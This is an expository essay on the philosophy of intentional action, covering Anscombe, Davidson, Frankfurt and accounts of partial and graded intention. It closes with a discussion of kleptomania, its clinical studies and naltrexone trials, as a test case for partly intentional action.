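# Degrees of intentional action, and when a system that gives no reasons has goals

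## What makes an action intentional, and what can be missing?

An action is intentional if the agent does it on purpose under at least one description. The philosophy of action starts from the contrast between doing something and having something happen to you. A man may raise his arm to hail a taxi, or his arm may go up because someone tickles him in his sleep. Wittgenstein asked what is left over if you subtract the arm's going up from the person's raising it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* treats this as the most common way of posing the field's central question.

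In the ordinary case of intentional action, a person knows what she is doing, has a reason for doing it (a consideration in light of which she acts, as distinct from any other cause of her behaviour), and can give that reason if asked. Other cases are less clear. People with kleptomania, a disorder of recurrent impulses to steal, take things they have no use for. People who carry out a suggestion that a hypnotist gave them earlier may sincerely give a wrong explanation of what they did. Engineers now train computer systems that steer towards an outcome but have no reasons to state. Whether any of this behaviour is intentional, or partly so, depends on which features of the ordinary case matter. Three accounts have shaped the discussion of that question.

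One small action can illustrate all of them. Ruth burns the toast and opens the kitchen window to let the smoke out. In doing so, she turns a handle, cools the room and happens to let in the neighbour's cat.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes three senses. We can use "Why?" to ask Ruth's husband for his evidence when he predicts that the window will be open tonight, to ask for the cause when the window flies open in a storm, or to ask Ruth for her reason when she is opening it. Anscombe meant the last of these.

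She could not define that sense as the one that asks for a reason for acting, because she was trying to explain what a reason for acting is. So she looked instead for answers that reject the question.

The plainest such answer is "I was not aware I was doing that". If the neighbour asks Ruth why she is letting his cat in, and she truthfully gives this answer, then she did not let the cat in intentionally. She did open the window intentionally, though opening the window and letting the cat in were the same action under two descriptions. Anscombe's own example, reprinted in *Anscombe's Intention* on the teaching site God and the Good Life, is a man who knows he is sawing a plank but does not know that the wood is oak or that it belongs to Smith. The answer is not always believable. If he says he did not know he was sawing a plank at all, his listener has to guess at what he could mean.

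An agent can also reject the question because the movement was involuntary. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, cites Anscombe's example of the jerk the whole body sometimes gives on the edge of sleep. The sleeper knows about the jerk but did not do it for anything. The question also does not apply if the true answer merely names a cause. Someone asked why they knocked a cup off the table might say, "I thought I saw a face at the window and it made me jump." The fright caused the movement but was not a reason for it. A past event can still be a reason, in the explanatory sense, as when someone kills a man because "he killed my father." On Singh's reading, the difference is that the avenger regards the past event as bad and his own act as doing harm in return, while the person who jumped saw no point in knocking over the cup.

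Suppose there is no smoke, Ruth opens the window anyway, and when someone asks why, she says "for no particular reason". Anscombe held that this answers the question, just as "none" answers the question of how much money is in someone's pocket. She treated "I don't know why I did it" in the same way. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Essays on Anscombe's Intention* stresses, her claim is that the question applies wherever there is intention, which is weaker than the claim that it always has an answer. But if Ruth took every window in the house off its hinges at midnight for no particular reason, we would not understand her. Acts without reasons also depend on a practice in which people mostly have them. Anscombe argued that if nobody ever gave any answer but these, there would be no such question and no such thing as intentional action.

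O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, thinks the comparison with asking how much money is in a pocket fails. "How much?" does not presuppose a sum above zero, so "none" is a direct answer. But "Why are you doing that?", in the relevant sense, presupposes that the agent has a reason, and "no reason" corrects that presupposition, much as "I didn't steal the tarts" corrects "Why did you steal the tarts?". O'Brien argues that someone who idly but knowingly drums her fingers on a table acts intentionally, even though the question is faulty. If anything unites the drumming with opening a window to clear smoke, it is the agent's knowledge of what she is doing. This seems right about the finger-drummer. On this view, "Why?" is still a good guide to the intentional actions of creatures who usually act for reasons, but the account depends mainly on the agent's knowledge.

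A person normally knows whether her knee is bent without looking, and without relying on a tingle or any other separate sensation as a sign. Anscombe called this knowledge without observation. Ruth can also say that she is opening the window without watching her hand, whereas her neighbour has to look. Knowledge without observation covers more than intentional actions, since it includes the position of one's limbs and the jerk before sleep. Anscombe called an agent's knowledge of her own intentional actions practical knowledge. It sets a standard for the action, whereas ordinary knowledge has to fit facts that are already there. In her example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the purchases, the error is in the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match them, the error is in what he did.

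The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that an agent can do something intentionally without knowing that he is doing it. In his example, a writer presses hard on a pad, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies. He is not confident that he is succeeding, but if he is, Davidson said, he is doing it intentionally. Defenders of Anscombe reply that if the writer can check and press again, he does know he is making ten copies, in the sense that someone halfway across a road knows she is crossing it. If he has only one try, they say, success depends too much on luck to be intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the example far from decisive but describes a harder one, due to John Schwenkler. A man is filling a cistern in a place where he knows that several cisterns are broken, but not which ones. His is sound, and he is filling it intentionally and in full control, yet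 he can say only that he thinks he is filling it. Both men meet Davidson's weaker requirement, which is that an agent must know what he is doing under at least one description that makes it intentional, such as pressing hard or pumping.

### Davidson's causes and the climber

Davidson agreed with Anscombe that one action can have many descriptions, and that a reason shows what the agent saw in acting. But in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) he rejected her view that giving a reason is a different kind of thing from giving a cause. He took a reason to be a desire (or some other favourable attitude) together with a belief that the action will serve it. Ruth wants the smoke gone and believes that opening the window will let it out. This desire and belief justify her action, at least from her point of view, and also cause it.

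Davidson's argument relies on cases in which people have more reasons than they act on. Suppose Ruth would also like to hear whether the rain has stopped, and believes she could hear better with the window open. That desire and belief would also justify opening it, but she opened it because of the smoke. On Davidson's proposal, this is true because the thought of the smoke caused her to open it and the thought of the rain did not. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes need another account of the "because". One of their answers is that Ruth would have opened the window for the smoke even with no interest in the rain, but would not have opened it for the rain alone. The two sides then disagree about what makes such counterfactual statements true. Causal theorists will say that causes do, while their opponents hold that explanation by purpose is basic and needs no underlying causes.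 The causal account is simpler here, which is probably part of why it became the standard view.

It has a famous hole in it, though, and Davidson found it himself. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could be rid of them by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. He had a desire and a belief that would, in their grim way, justify letting go, and they caused him to let go. But he did not do it intentionally. (Ruth could be in the same position: wanting the smoke out before the alarm sounds makes her so flustered that her elbow catches the handle and the window swings open.)

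The example shows that a reason can cause exactly the movement it is a reason for without the movement being intentional. Reasons may still be causes, but they have to cause the movement in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what the right way is. Many have tried. One popular proposal requires that the movement be sensitive to circumstances. The climber's hands would have opened in the same way if the rope had been stickier, or if he had noticed a safety latch on his harness, whereas Ruth normally pushes harder when the frame sticks and stops if she sees the cat on the sill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution. According to Singh, Anscombe thought the problem ruled out the whole approach of starting with a mere event and adding features, such as a mental cause, until it becomes an action.

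### Frankfurt's guidance

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt disagreed with the causal theorists about what distinguishes an action from a mere movement of the body. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he proposed that the difference is, as *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* puts it, whether the agent is in control of her movements, whatever their causes. His test therefore examines what happens during the movement. The climber fails it because nothing he wants or believes is steering his fingers as they open.

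Frankfurt called this control guidance. Ferrero (2008), in *Action*, explains it as the agent's ability and readiness to compensate when something interferes, and to do nothing when no adjustment is needed. The readiness matters as much as the adjusting. If a breeze opens the window at just the speed Ruth wants, she need not touch it. The movement is still under her guidance the whole time, because her hand is near and she would catch the frame if it swung too far.

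Adjustment alone is not enough for action. Pupils widen as the light fades, but nobody widens them as an action. Frankfurt's answer was that a local mechanism makes that adjustment, while in action the agent as a whole is responsible for the adjustment. This distinction is easy to accept for a person, but it is less clear how to draw it in a simpler creature or machine.

Frankfurt accepted part of this view. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a spider walking across a table directly controls its legs, and their movements serve to take it from one place to another. Butterfill's *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders*, a set of lecture notes, lays out the reasoning. Spiders, like people, can be active or passive with respect to the movements of their bodies, and the contrast is the same in both. So whatever makes the difference must be something a spider can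 have, and spiders don't seem able to form intentions or act on justifying reasons.

One can resist this argument in two ways. Butterfill asks, in *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, whether we are sure that spiders have no intentions. If they do have them, the argument does not threaten Davidson. One can also deny that the contrast is the same in people as in other animals. A tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle holds that what people do intentionally differs in kind from what other animals do. On Ferrero's account, Frankfurt himself thought that guidance is all that intentional behaviour requires in animals and small children, but that a person who can reflect on her motives must also identify with them. An addict who reaches for the drug in spite of herself guides her hand but does not identify with her motive. Later writers have extended guidance to cover passive, automatic and habitual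 actions. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), a critical review, finds fault with the versions so far and recommends a return to Anscombe.

### Five marks that can come apart

Ruth's opening of the window has everything that these philosophers care about:

- she controls the movement as it unfolds;
- it brings about an outcome she wants, a kitchen without smoke;
- she is aware of what she is doing;
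- she has a reason for doing it;
- she can state the reason, and state it truly.

The five go together so often that it is easy to take one as proof of another. But they separate in quite humdrum behaviour.

While the smoke clears, Ruth's tongue wanders over the backs of her teeth. Brian O'Shaughnessy, in *The Will* (1980), used idle tongue movements as examples of what he called sub-intentional acts. Unlike a twitch, the movement is something Ruth can stop as soon as she notices it. Until then she is not aware of moving her tongue and has no aim or reason for moving it. If asked why she was doing it, she would have to say that she hadn't known she was, so by Anscombe's test the movement is not intentional. Davidson's theory does not even class it as an action, because he required some description under which the agent does the thing intentionally. O'Shaughnessy nevertheless thought it was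 something she does. Frankfurt's account allows for that if she is guiding her tongue, but it is hard to be sure that she is, because if a crumb got in the way, she might just as well stop as work round it. O'Brien's finger-drummer has no more reason for drumming than Ruth has for moving her tongue, but she knows what her fingers are doing, and that seems to be enough to make the drumming intentional.

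Then the smoke alarm goes off anyway and Ruth slams the window in a fury. Rosalind Hursthouse's *Arational Actions* (1991) discusses acts done in the grip of an emotion and for no further end, such as jumping for joy, or gouging the eyes out of a photograph of someone you hate. Hursthouse argued that such acts are intentional although no desire and belief of the usual kind explain them. Ruth does not think that slamming the window will silence the alarm or achieve anything else, but she controls what she does, knows that she is doing it, and can say afterwards that she was furious. A follower of Davidson can answer that Ruth wanted to slam the window and believed that she was slamming it. This answer fits the theory as stated, but the belief no longer connects her act with a further end, as her belief about the window and the smoke did in the original case. The act is still intelligible,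 since anyone who has lost their temper understands it. Singh points out that on Anscombe's view even an act done for no reason is in some sense intelligible, so it may be wrong to call every such act arational.

A person can also have a reason for acting without being able to state it correctly. For example, Ruth might open the window because she wants to overhear the neighbours quarrelling, but tell everyone, and believe herself, that she did it because the kitchen was stuffy. Her explanation is a confabulation, a sincere but false account of why she acted. Speaks reconstructs from Anscombe's text the requirement that an agent who acts intentionally must know why she acts. He uses this kind of self-deception as a counterexample to the requirement, and sees no way around it. Nothing in Ruth's case suggests that her self-deception makes her action less intentional.

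Ferrero writes that agency comes in various kinds and degrees, and some philosophers treat the marks of intentional action as a cluster, so that an action with only some of them is partly intentional. (This is different from a partial intention, which the agent holds to less than full degree.) Anscombe would have disliked the list as a recipe. She argued that to call an action intentional is to place the event under a certain form of description, not to mention an extra feature that it has at the time. She discussed intention in animals under the same heading. People ask why a cat is creeping through the grass and answer that it is stalking a bird, even though the cat can't give them that reason.

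People easily talk about machines in the same way. In machine learning, a policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that maps what a system observes to what it does, such as camera images to the movements of a robot arm. The philosopher Michael Bratman uses the word differently, for a general intention such as a person's intention to exercise once a week. A robot arm with a good policy for opening windows would push harder when the frame stuck and stop once the window was open, which is at least the outward form of what Frankfurt described. The arm would have no answer to "Why?", true or false, and philosophers disagree about whether this kind of control is enough for having a goal.

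## In what senses can intention come in degrees?

When people call an action half-intended or not entirely deliberate, they can mean at least four things. The person may be only weakly committed, as when Ruth plans to visit her sister on Saturday but is ready to drop the plan if it rains. The movement may have only some of the usual marks of intentional action, as when her tongue wanders over her teeth without her noticing. She may have less control than usual, as when she opens the window with fingers so cold that she can barely steer the handle. Or an observer may be unsure whether she acted at all, as when her neighbour sees the window open from across the street and cannot tell whether Ruth pushed it or the wind caught it.

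The neighbour's difficulty concerns his own confidence, not the degree of Ruth's intention. If he fetches his glasses and sees her hand on the frame, his confidence that she opened it on purpose may rise from 50 to 99 per cent, though nothing about Ruth has changed. Her husband, standing next to her, was certain all along, so if an observer's confidence were a degree of intention, her action would have had two degrees at once. An observer can also be more or less confident about something that itself has a degree. The neighbour might be 90 per cent sure that Ruth is only half committed to visiting her sister, and his confidence is separate from the degree of her commitment.

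A partial intention is a state of the agent, a partly intentional action is something she does, and an uncertain attribution reflects an observer's ignorance. These vary independently. Ruth can waver about the visit until Saturday morning and then drive to her sister's entirely on purpose. A gambler can fully intend to roll a six, and roll one, without rolling it intentionally.

### Two plans for the same end

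Richard Holton introduced partial intentions in *Partial Belief, Partial Intention* (2008). Archer's *Do We Need Partial Intentions?* discusses Holton's example of overdue library books. You will lose your borrowing privileges unless you return or renew the books today. The best option is to drop them off on the way home from a seminar, but you know you may well be thinking about the discussion and cycle past the library. You could renew them online instead, but the password is at home, so you would need to bring your laptop, which you normally leave at work. You set off with both the books and the laptop in your bag.

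It is hard to say what this person, whom Archer calls Richard, intends. He can't carry out both plans, since returning the books leaves nothing to renew. If he fully intended both, he would be irrational, because he knows they are incompatible, but he seems sensible. If he merely intended to return or renew the books, either would do, and it would be hard to explain why he has to pack for both.

Holton answered that Richard partially intends each. On his definition, an intention is partial if the agent also has at least one alternative intention designed to achieve the same end. According to the abstract in Holton's *Bibliography*, partial intentions are related to all-out intentions much as partial beliefs are to all-out beliefs. Someone can rationally give some credence to rain and some to no rain, though both can't happen. Holton thought we should be equally lenient with partial intentions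 that can't both succeed.

Archer objects that Holton describes the cases without explaining them. Philosophers use partial belief to explain, among other things, how a historian can believe every claim in her book and also believe that the book contains a mistake somewhere. Nobody would define partial belief as being in her position. Likewise, if partial intentions are to explain how Richard can rationally have two rival plans, a partial intention can't be defined as having two rival plans. The parallel with belief is also weak because a woman who half believes that she will be promoted may never have thought about not being promoted, whereas Holton's partial intentions come at least in pairs.

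Archer's other objection is that ordinary intentions already account for the case. Richard fully intends to try to return the books and to try to renew them, and he can try both even though he can't succeed at both. Holton had anticipated this objection, writing that the library isn't under siege and that if you get home to find the books still in your bag, you never even tried to return them. Archer answers that a bad memory is as real an obstacle as a siege, and that people can intend to try and then fail to try, just as someone can intend to kick a ball and have a stroke first. Both replies seem right, although the second fits awkwardly with Archer's claim that Richard was already trying to return the books when he packed them.

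Richard's case may have a simpler description. Ginet, in a review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, suggests that Richard intends to return the books if he remembers and to renew them online if he doesn't. Archer rejects conditional readings, arguing that "if I don't return them, I'll renew them" is logically equivalent to "I'll return them or renew them", which Richard could satisfy without the laptop. Archer rejects them too quickly, because a person who plans for something he thinks may well happen has a reason to prepare for it, and the laptop in the bag is good evidence that the condition is part of Richard's plan.

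Conditional intentions are less helpful when the attempts are simultaneous, because neither attempt depends on the other failing. Ginet imagines someone at a pair of double doors who knows that they open only one way but not which, and who pushes one while pulling the other. Ginet can still describe her using only full intentions. She intends to push and to pull, and to get the doors open by one or the other. Holton's cases therefore don't require partial intentions. Even if they did, his partial intentions would not come in degrees, because whether an intention has a rival is not a matter of degree.

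### Commitment as a number

Goldstein (2016), in *A Preface Paradox for Intention*, argues that intentions come in degrees. In his example, Susan wants to visit twenty cathedrals in Europe, each with an entrance fee, but can afford only nineteen. She is quite sure that a strike or a special event will keep her out of at least one, so she makes detailed plans for all twenty and also plans to skip at least one.

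Susan seems rational, but she can't obey both of two rules that many philosophers accept. The first forbids intending an action while also intending not to do it, and the second requires a person who intends several things to intend them all together. If Susan intended all twenty visits together, she would contradict her intention to skip one. Holton's definition doesn't apply to the visits, because they serve no common end and no two of them are rivals. Goldstein finds it plausible that an agent with two incompatible aims only intends to try to achieve each, but much less plausible that Susan only intends to try to visit each cathedral, since she has twenty aims and will achieve nearly all of them.

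On Goldstein's solution, a person who fully intends to do something is disposed to do it, not to reconsider whether to do it, and to look for means of doing it. Dispositions come in degrees, and he measures a disposition's degree by the proportion of relevant possible cases in which it manifests. A glass is more disposed to shatter than to shatter into over a hundred pieces, because more of the possible drops would shatter it than would break it into that many pieces. The degree of an intention is a weighted sum of the degrees of the person's three dispositions, and the intention is full if the sum is high enough.

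Suppose Ruth intends to return a borrowed drill. She would return it in 80 per cent of cases, treat the question of whether to return it as settled in 95 per cent, and look for ways to return it in 95 per cent. If we weight these three dispositions equally (Goldstein leaves the weights open), their average gives her intention a degree of 0.9. None of these dispositions includes an ability to say why she is returning the drill.

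Now give her ten independent errands, each of which she intends to degree 0.9. Her degree of intention to do all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

and her degree of intention to leave at least one undone is about 0.65. If a full intention requires 0.8, she fully intends each errand without fully intending to do all of them. With Susan's twenty cathedrals at 0.9 each, the figures are 0.12 and 0.88, so she fully intends each visit and also fully intends to miss at least one.

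Without independence, the rules of probability allow Ruth's degree of intention to do all ten errands to be anywhere between 0 and 0.9. An obvious objection is that a busy person with twenty errands expects to miss one, but we wouldn't normally say that she intends to miss one. Goldstein can reply that if she is set on finishing the list, her degrees of intention are not independent, even if her chances of success are.

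Goldstein also needs to show that degrees of intention should obey the probability rules. No degree can be negative, anything logically guaranteed must get degree 1, and the degree to which someone intends to do one or the other of two mutually exclusive actions must be the sum of their degrees. Proportions of cases largely follow these rules. If Ruth goes to the bank in 30 cases out of a hundred and to the baker instead in 20, she goes to one or the other in 50. For the other two dispositions, though, Goldstein has to assume that a rational agent does not commit herself, in her reasoning, to incompatible actions, which is close to one of the rules he began with. He also assumes that the weights are the same for every action, and that if someone can intend an action to some degree, she can intend its opposite to some degree too. It follows that everyone intends, to degree 1, either to go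 to the shop or not to go. He suggests that this sounds odd only because it is too obvious to be worth mentioning.

A more serious difficulty, which Goldstein acknowledges, is that people can be extremely determined to do extremely difficult things. A mountaineer may be set on a summit that she would reach in one case out of fifty. Her weak disposition to reach it lowers her degree of intention, even though she lacks control over the outcome rather than commitment. Goldstein's remedy is to count the cases in which she tries, which complicates his proof. Some such change seems necessary, since otherwise the number mixes commitment with control, two of the things "degree" can mean.

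In his second argument, which doesn't depend on the three dispositions, Goldstein compares a person's intentions with a goal, meaning a complete description of how things might best go. Her intentions match a goal perfectly if she intends every action it includes to degree 1 and every other action to degree 0. Their distance from the goal is the sum of the squared differences from that perfect match. Suppose Ruth intends to go to the bank to degree 0.7 and intends not to go to degree 0.7. If the goal includes going, her distance from it is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, and the distance is the same if the goal includes staying at home. Had she intended each to degree 0.5, the distance would have been 0.5 in both cases. Goldstein adapts a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, a founder of subjective probability theory, to show that whenever a person's degrees of intention break the probability rules, some other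 set of degrees is closer to every possible goal, and that this never happens when they obey the rules.

This assumes that good intentions are those that match a goal, rather than those that help to bring it about. Goldstein defends the assumption with a case from Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a mildly nasty toxin the next day, whether or not you then drink it. Forming the intention would make you rich, but most people find it irrational to intend to drink something that they will have no reason to drink. The argument also assumes that intentions have degrees, so it can't persuade someone who denies this.

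The philosopher Colin McGinn argues in *Degrees of Intention* that intention comes in degrees in one sense but not in another. We don't ordinarily say that someone weakly intends to go to the shops, and it is hard to imagine only partly deciding to go swimming. But intentions come from beliefs and desires, which vary in strength. A man who mildly wants a beer and thinks there is probably none nearby seems to have a weaker intention than a pineapple lover who is sure there is a pineapple round the corner. McGinn's explanation is that beliefs and desires produce an intention, which then triggers an action. As an effect of beliefs and desires, the intention is more or less forceful, but as a trigger it either operates or doesn't, because you either bang a drum thirteen times or you don't. He suggests splitting the concept of intention in two.

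Graded causes needn't have graded effects. A mouse may press lightly or heavily on a trap, and the trap either springs or doesn't. But Goldstein's theory can accommodate both halves of McGinn's view, because it includes both a graded commitment and a threshold for full intention. On Goldstein's formula, if a full intention gains value R when it matches a goal and loses W when it conflicts with one, it is worth having when its degree exceeds W/(W + R). The threshold of 0.8 in the errands example suits someone who loses four times as much value from a conflict as they gain from a match.

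### Counting the marks

McGinn is right that an action either happens or doesn't, but one that happens could still be more or less intentional if the marks of intentional action form a cluster. The best-known list of marks comes from psychology. In 1997, Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe asked people to rate how intentional various behaviours were, and found that they largely agreed. Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, repeated the study with samples of 46 and 817 people and again found high agreement. Supplying a definition of "intentional" made no detectable difference.

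Malle and Knobe went on to identify five components of the everyday concept:

- a desire for an outcome;
- a belief that the action will lead to it;
- an intention to perform the action;
- the skill to perform it;
- awareness of performing it.

On Malle and Knobe's model, people look for a desire and a belief before they attribute an intention, and for skill and awareness as well before they agree that someone acted intentionally. Being able to state one's reason is not one of these five components, and the number of components present does not measure how intentional an action is. In one of their experiments, a man wants a penny to land on heads, and it does. Participants were willing to say that he intended it to land on heads, but would say that he did it intentionally only if they had evidence that he had acquired the skill. Without the skill he still had the other four components, but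 participants did not conclude that the action was mostly intentional.

A rating in the middle of the scale could mean that the action was half intentional, or that the rater couldn't tell. Chandrashekar and colleagues also found higher average ratings when participants took the perspective of the person acting than when they took an observer's, so some of the variation in ratings comes from the point of view rather than the behaviour. Malle and Knobe (2001) set aside what intentions really are and study only how people use the concept.

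*Intentional action in folk psychology* (Knobe, 2003) reports four experiments in which the moral qualities of a behaviour also strongly affected whether people called it intentional. In the best-known case, a company chairman approves a profitable programme although he knows it will harm the environment, which he does not care about. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. If the programme will help the environment instead, and he cares just as little, most say he did not help it intentionally. In the harm case, he neither wants nor intends the damage, so people do not treat all five components as necessary here.

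In *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, Knobe and Burra (2006) report that people say an agent had an intention based on their beliefs about his state of mind, but whether they say he acted intentionally depends partly on how good or bad they think the behaviour was. Holton offers an explanation on which this difference need not be a mistake. A person breaks a norm intentionally if he breaks it knowingly, but he conforms to a norm intentionally only if it guides him. If Holton is right, no single list of marks will fit both intentionally breaking a norm and intentionally conforming to one.

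### A ladder of agency

In *From My Arm Rising to Me Raising It*, Rigato (2019) starts from how behaviour feels to the person whose body is moving. She arranges reports from patients and everyday life into seven levels.

| Level | Present besides the movement | Examples | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zombie-like behaviour | nothing | a hand that acts against its owner's will; putting keys down absent-mindedly | none |
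| Alienated behaviour | awareness, an implanted intention | hypnosis; brain damage that makes patients use whatever object they see | none |
| Reactive behaviour | awareness | sudden tics; the nervous climber's grip | none |
| Purposive behaviour | awareness, an inner drive | tics with a warning urge; kleptomania; addiction; anger | with effort |
| Spontaneous action | awareness, a standing intention | making breakfast | easy |
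| Action on the spot | awareness, an intention, a fast decision | picking a pair of socks | easy |
| Deliberative action | awareness, an intention, a decision, deliberation | whether to take a job far away | easy |

For Rigato, action begins when an agent uses her power to form intentions, so purposive behaviour alone does not count as action. A sign that the agent has used this power is reasons-responsiveness, meaning that she would act differently if there were good reason to. Both behaviour and action come in degrees. Rigato thinks many animals are capable of spontaneous actions and actions on the spot, but that only humans deliberate, as far as anyone can tell.

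The table shows what each case lacks, but its rows don't form a single scale. Rigato puts absent-minded movements on the same level as those of the rebellious hand, because neither involves awareness or intention. Yet Ruth can stop her tongue as soon as she notices it, while a patient who sees her hand unbuttoning her shirt has to hold it back with the other one. Two movements on the same level can therefore differ greatly in how much control the person has. Alienated behaviour also ranks below purposive behaviour, although alienated behaviour involves an intention of a kind and purposive behaviour involves only a drive.

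If one action has every mark of intentional action that another has and at least one more, it is reasonable to call it more intentional. If each has a mark the other lacks, there is no obvious way to rank them. For example, one action might involve awareness but no control, and the other control but no awareness. Five marks that are simply present or absent give 32 combinations and 496 pairs of different combinations. In 211 of these pairs, one combination includes everything in the other and more. Ranking the combinations in the remaining 285 pairs requires a decision about how much weight each mark gets. These figures only illustrate the problem, because real marks are not independent, and control and awareness themselves come in degrees. A profile that lists each mark separately avoids the decision, and some writers describe the agency of artificial systems this way.

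A threshold on the number of marks works no better. O'Brien's finger-drummer seems to drum intentionally even without a reason, while the man with the penny has four of Malle and Knobe's five components and still does not make it land on heads intentionally. Rigato draws the line by a particular kind of mark rather than a total, but this puts angry outbursts below the level of action, and Hursthouse, with good reason, counted many of them as intentional. Whether an action is intentional evidently depends on which marks are present and how they are connected. So someone who calls Ruth's tongue movement partly intentional says very little unless they add that she could have stopped it and didn't know she was making it.

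## Does a person with kleptomania steal intentionally?

Kleptomania looks like a good example of partly intentional action, because people who have it know that they are stealing but often can't say why. Psychiatrists diagnose it by five criteria:

- the person repeatedly fails to resist impulses to steal objects that she needs neither for her own use nor for their monetary value;
- her tension mounts just before the theft;
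- she feels pleasure, gratification or relief during it;
- she is not stealing out of anger or revenge, or in response to a delusion or hallucination;
- conduct disorder, a manic episode or antisocial personality disorder does not explain the stealing better.

The American Psychiatric Association kept these criteria almost unchanged in the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual (2013). The objects need not be worthless, since many patients steal desirable things, and some get a greater thrill from more expensive ones. Afterwards they may hoard what they took, give it away, throw it out or return it to the shop. The first criterion also leaves open whether the person could have resisted. A dieter who eats too many biscuits every night also repeatedly fails to resist, but may have been able to.

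Pacific Standard's *Been Caught Stealing* describes a typical theft. A shopper is on her way to pay for a $200 cashmere sweater when she grabs a $5 pair of socks and stuffs them into her bag, her heart pounding. Outside, she is baffled by what she did, because she could easily have paid for both.

### Planning, hiding and getting caught

According to the manual, people with kleptomania generally avoid stealing when immediate arrest is likely, such as in full view of a police officer, but they don't usually plan their thefts or fully consider the risk. This is a generalisation from clinical experience. Researchers who have interviewed groups of patients have mostly asked about arrests, triggers and lies, and the answers are only indirect evidence about avoidance.

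Grant and Kim (2002), in *An Open-Label Study of Naltrexone in the Treatment of Kleptomania*, described ten patients who had been stealing for an average of nearly 27 years and stole an average of 2.3 times a week. If that rate held throughout, the average patient had stolen about 3,200 times. Yet police had arrested only two of the ten, once each. People who stole without regard to who was watching could hardly have avoided arrest so often, although shops probably miss most thieves of any kind.

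Aboujaoude, Gamel and Koran (2004) interviewed 40 other patients for *Overview of Kleptomania and Phenomenological Description of 40 Patients*. Of these, 31 had been arrested for shoplifting and seven had served time in jail. The average was 2.4 arrests each, but the median patient had stolen four times in the previous fortnight, so they too must have got away with most of their thefts. All but one had lied to a spouse or close relative about the stealing, which shows that they could hide the habit but not that they took care while stealing.

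The evidence on planning is mixed. Half of Grant and Kim's patients said that the sights and sounds inside a shop set off the urge to steal, which fits a spur-of-the-moment theft. But four of the ten woke up wanting to steal, with no particular item in mind. Anyone who acts on such an urge has to get dressed, travel to a shop and choose something. Some patients leave work early to go shoplifting, which also takes a little planning.

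Kleptomania also differs from absent-mindedness. Ilgın and Göktaş (2026), in *A Case Report of Kleptomania Involved in the Forensic Process*, describe a man who stole twice within an hour and attributed the thefts to forgetfulness and momentary impulse. They regarded this as limited evidence for the diagnosis. If he really forgot to pay, he did not steal intentionally, because he did not know that he was taking the goods without paying. Patients with kleptomania typically know that they are doing so. Mouta, Correia and colleagues (2022), in *BIG LITTLE THIEFS*, note that these patients are aware the act is wrong and experience the impulse as alien to them.

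Nearly all of this evidence comes from what patients told interviewers. Many had answered advertisements for volunteers, and people who are ashamed of stealing have a motive to describe it as beyond their control.

### The naltrexone trial

Naltrexone blocks the brain's opioid receptors, and doctors use it to treat alcoholism and heroin addiction. Grant and Kim gave it to their ten patients for 11 weeks. By the end, two patients no longer had urges to steal and the other eight had weaker ones, but nine had stopped stealing, for about four weeks on average. So at least seven still had urges but were not acting on them.

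Everyone in that study knew they were taking the drug, and patients with kleptomania can improve for other reasons. *Efficacy of Pharmacological Interventions in Targeting Decision-Making Impairments* describes a trial of the antidepressant escitalopram in which patients first took the drug openly. The researchers then switched some of them to a placebo without telling them, and their relapse rate did not differ significantly from that of the patients who stayed on the drug.

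Grant, Kim and Odlaug (2009) therefore ran an eight-week, double-blind trial. They randomly assigned 25 people with kleptomania to naltrexone, at 50 to 150 mg a day, or to a placebo, and 23 completed it. Urges to steal (p = 0.032), stealing (p < 0.001) and total scores on a standard symptom scale (p = 0.001) fell more in the naltrexone group than in the placebo group. Pacific Standard reports that eight of the 12 people on naltrexone went into remission, compared with one of the 13 on the placebo, and that three of the 12 did not improve.

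This is good evidence that the drug helped, though from a very small sample, but weaker evidence about control. Jon Grant, who led the trial, said that the drug lessened the urge and left people better able to control what they did. A sceptic could answer that the urge merely became too weak to set off a theft, with no resisting involved. The earlier study supports Grant's reading, since the eight patients who still had urges found them easier to resist. Reflexes don't work this way, because a gentler tap on the knee makes the leg move less without making the movement easier to resist.

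### Does deciding make a difference?

The British philosopher A. J. Ayer (1954), in *Freedom and Necessity*, used kleptomania to explain what freedom is. He argued that an action is unfree when it is constrained, not merely when it has a cause. An ordinary thief decides whether to steal and could refrain if he decided to, so he acts freely, whatever caused his decision. The kleptomaniac either does not decide whether to steal or decides to no effect, because "whatever he resolved to do, he would steal all the same."

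This can't be literally true of Clare if she would have left the socks on the display had a police officer been standing beside it. Ayer could reply that he was talking about resolutions, and that fear might stop her without any decision on her part. Leaving the socks would show that her behaviour is sensitive to her circumstances, but not that she can make up her mind not to steal and stick to it.

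Another way to defend Ayer's claim is to apply it to the habit rather than to each theft. Grant compared the urge to a full bladder. Someone who needs to urinate can usually choose when and where, but can't hold out forever, whatever they resolve. If kleptomania works like this, Ayer was wrong about any given theft but right that the person will eventually steal.

Even this is too strong for some patients. Aboujaoude and colleagues recorded one patient who went 20 years without stealing, far longer than anyone can put off urinating, although the median patient's longest spell was just under three months. A woman of 77 who had begun stealing at 73 stopped with the help of therapy, an antidepressant and a self-imposed ban on shopping. We can't tell how much the ban contributed, but a person can prevent a theft by deciding to stay out of shops, even if they couldn't resist stealing once inside.

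Before the 2009 trial, the participants spent an average of 47 minutes a week shoplifting and another 114 minutes struggling with the urge. Whether to steal seems to have been an open question for them. Without a figure for how often they resisted, the fairest conclusion is that deciding makes less difference to a person with kleptomania than to an ordinary thief, but more than Ayer allowed.

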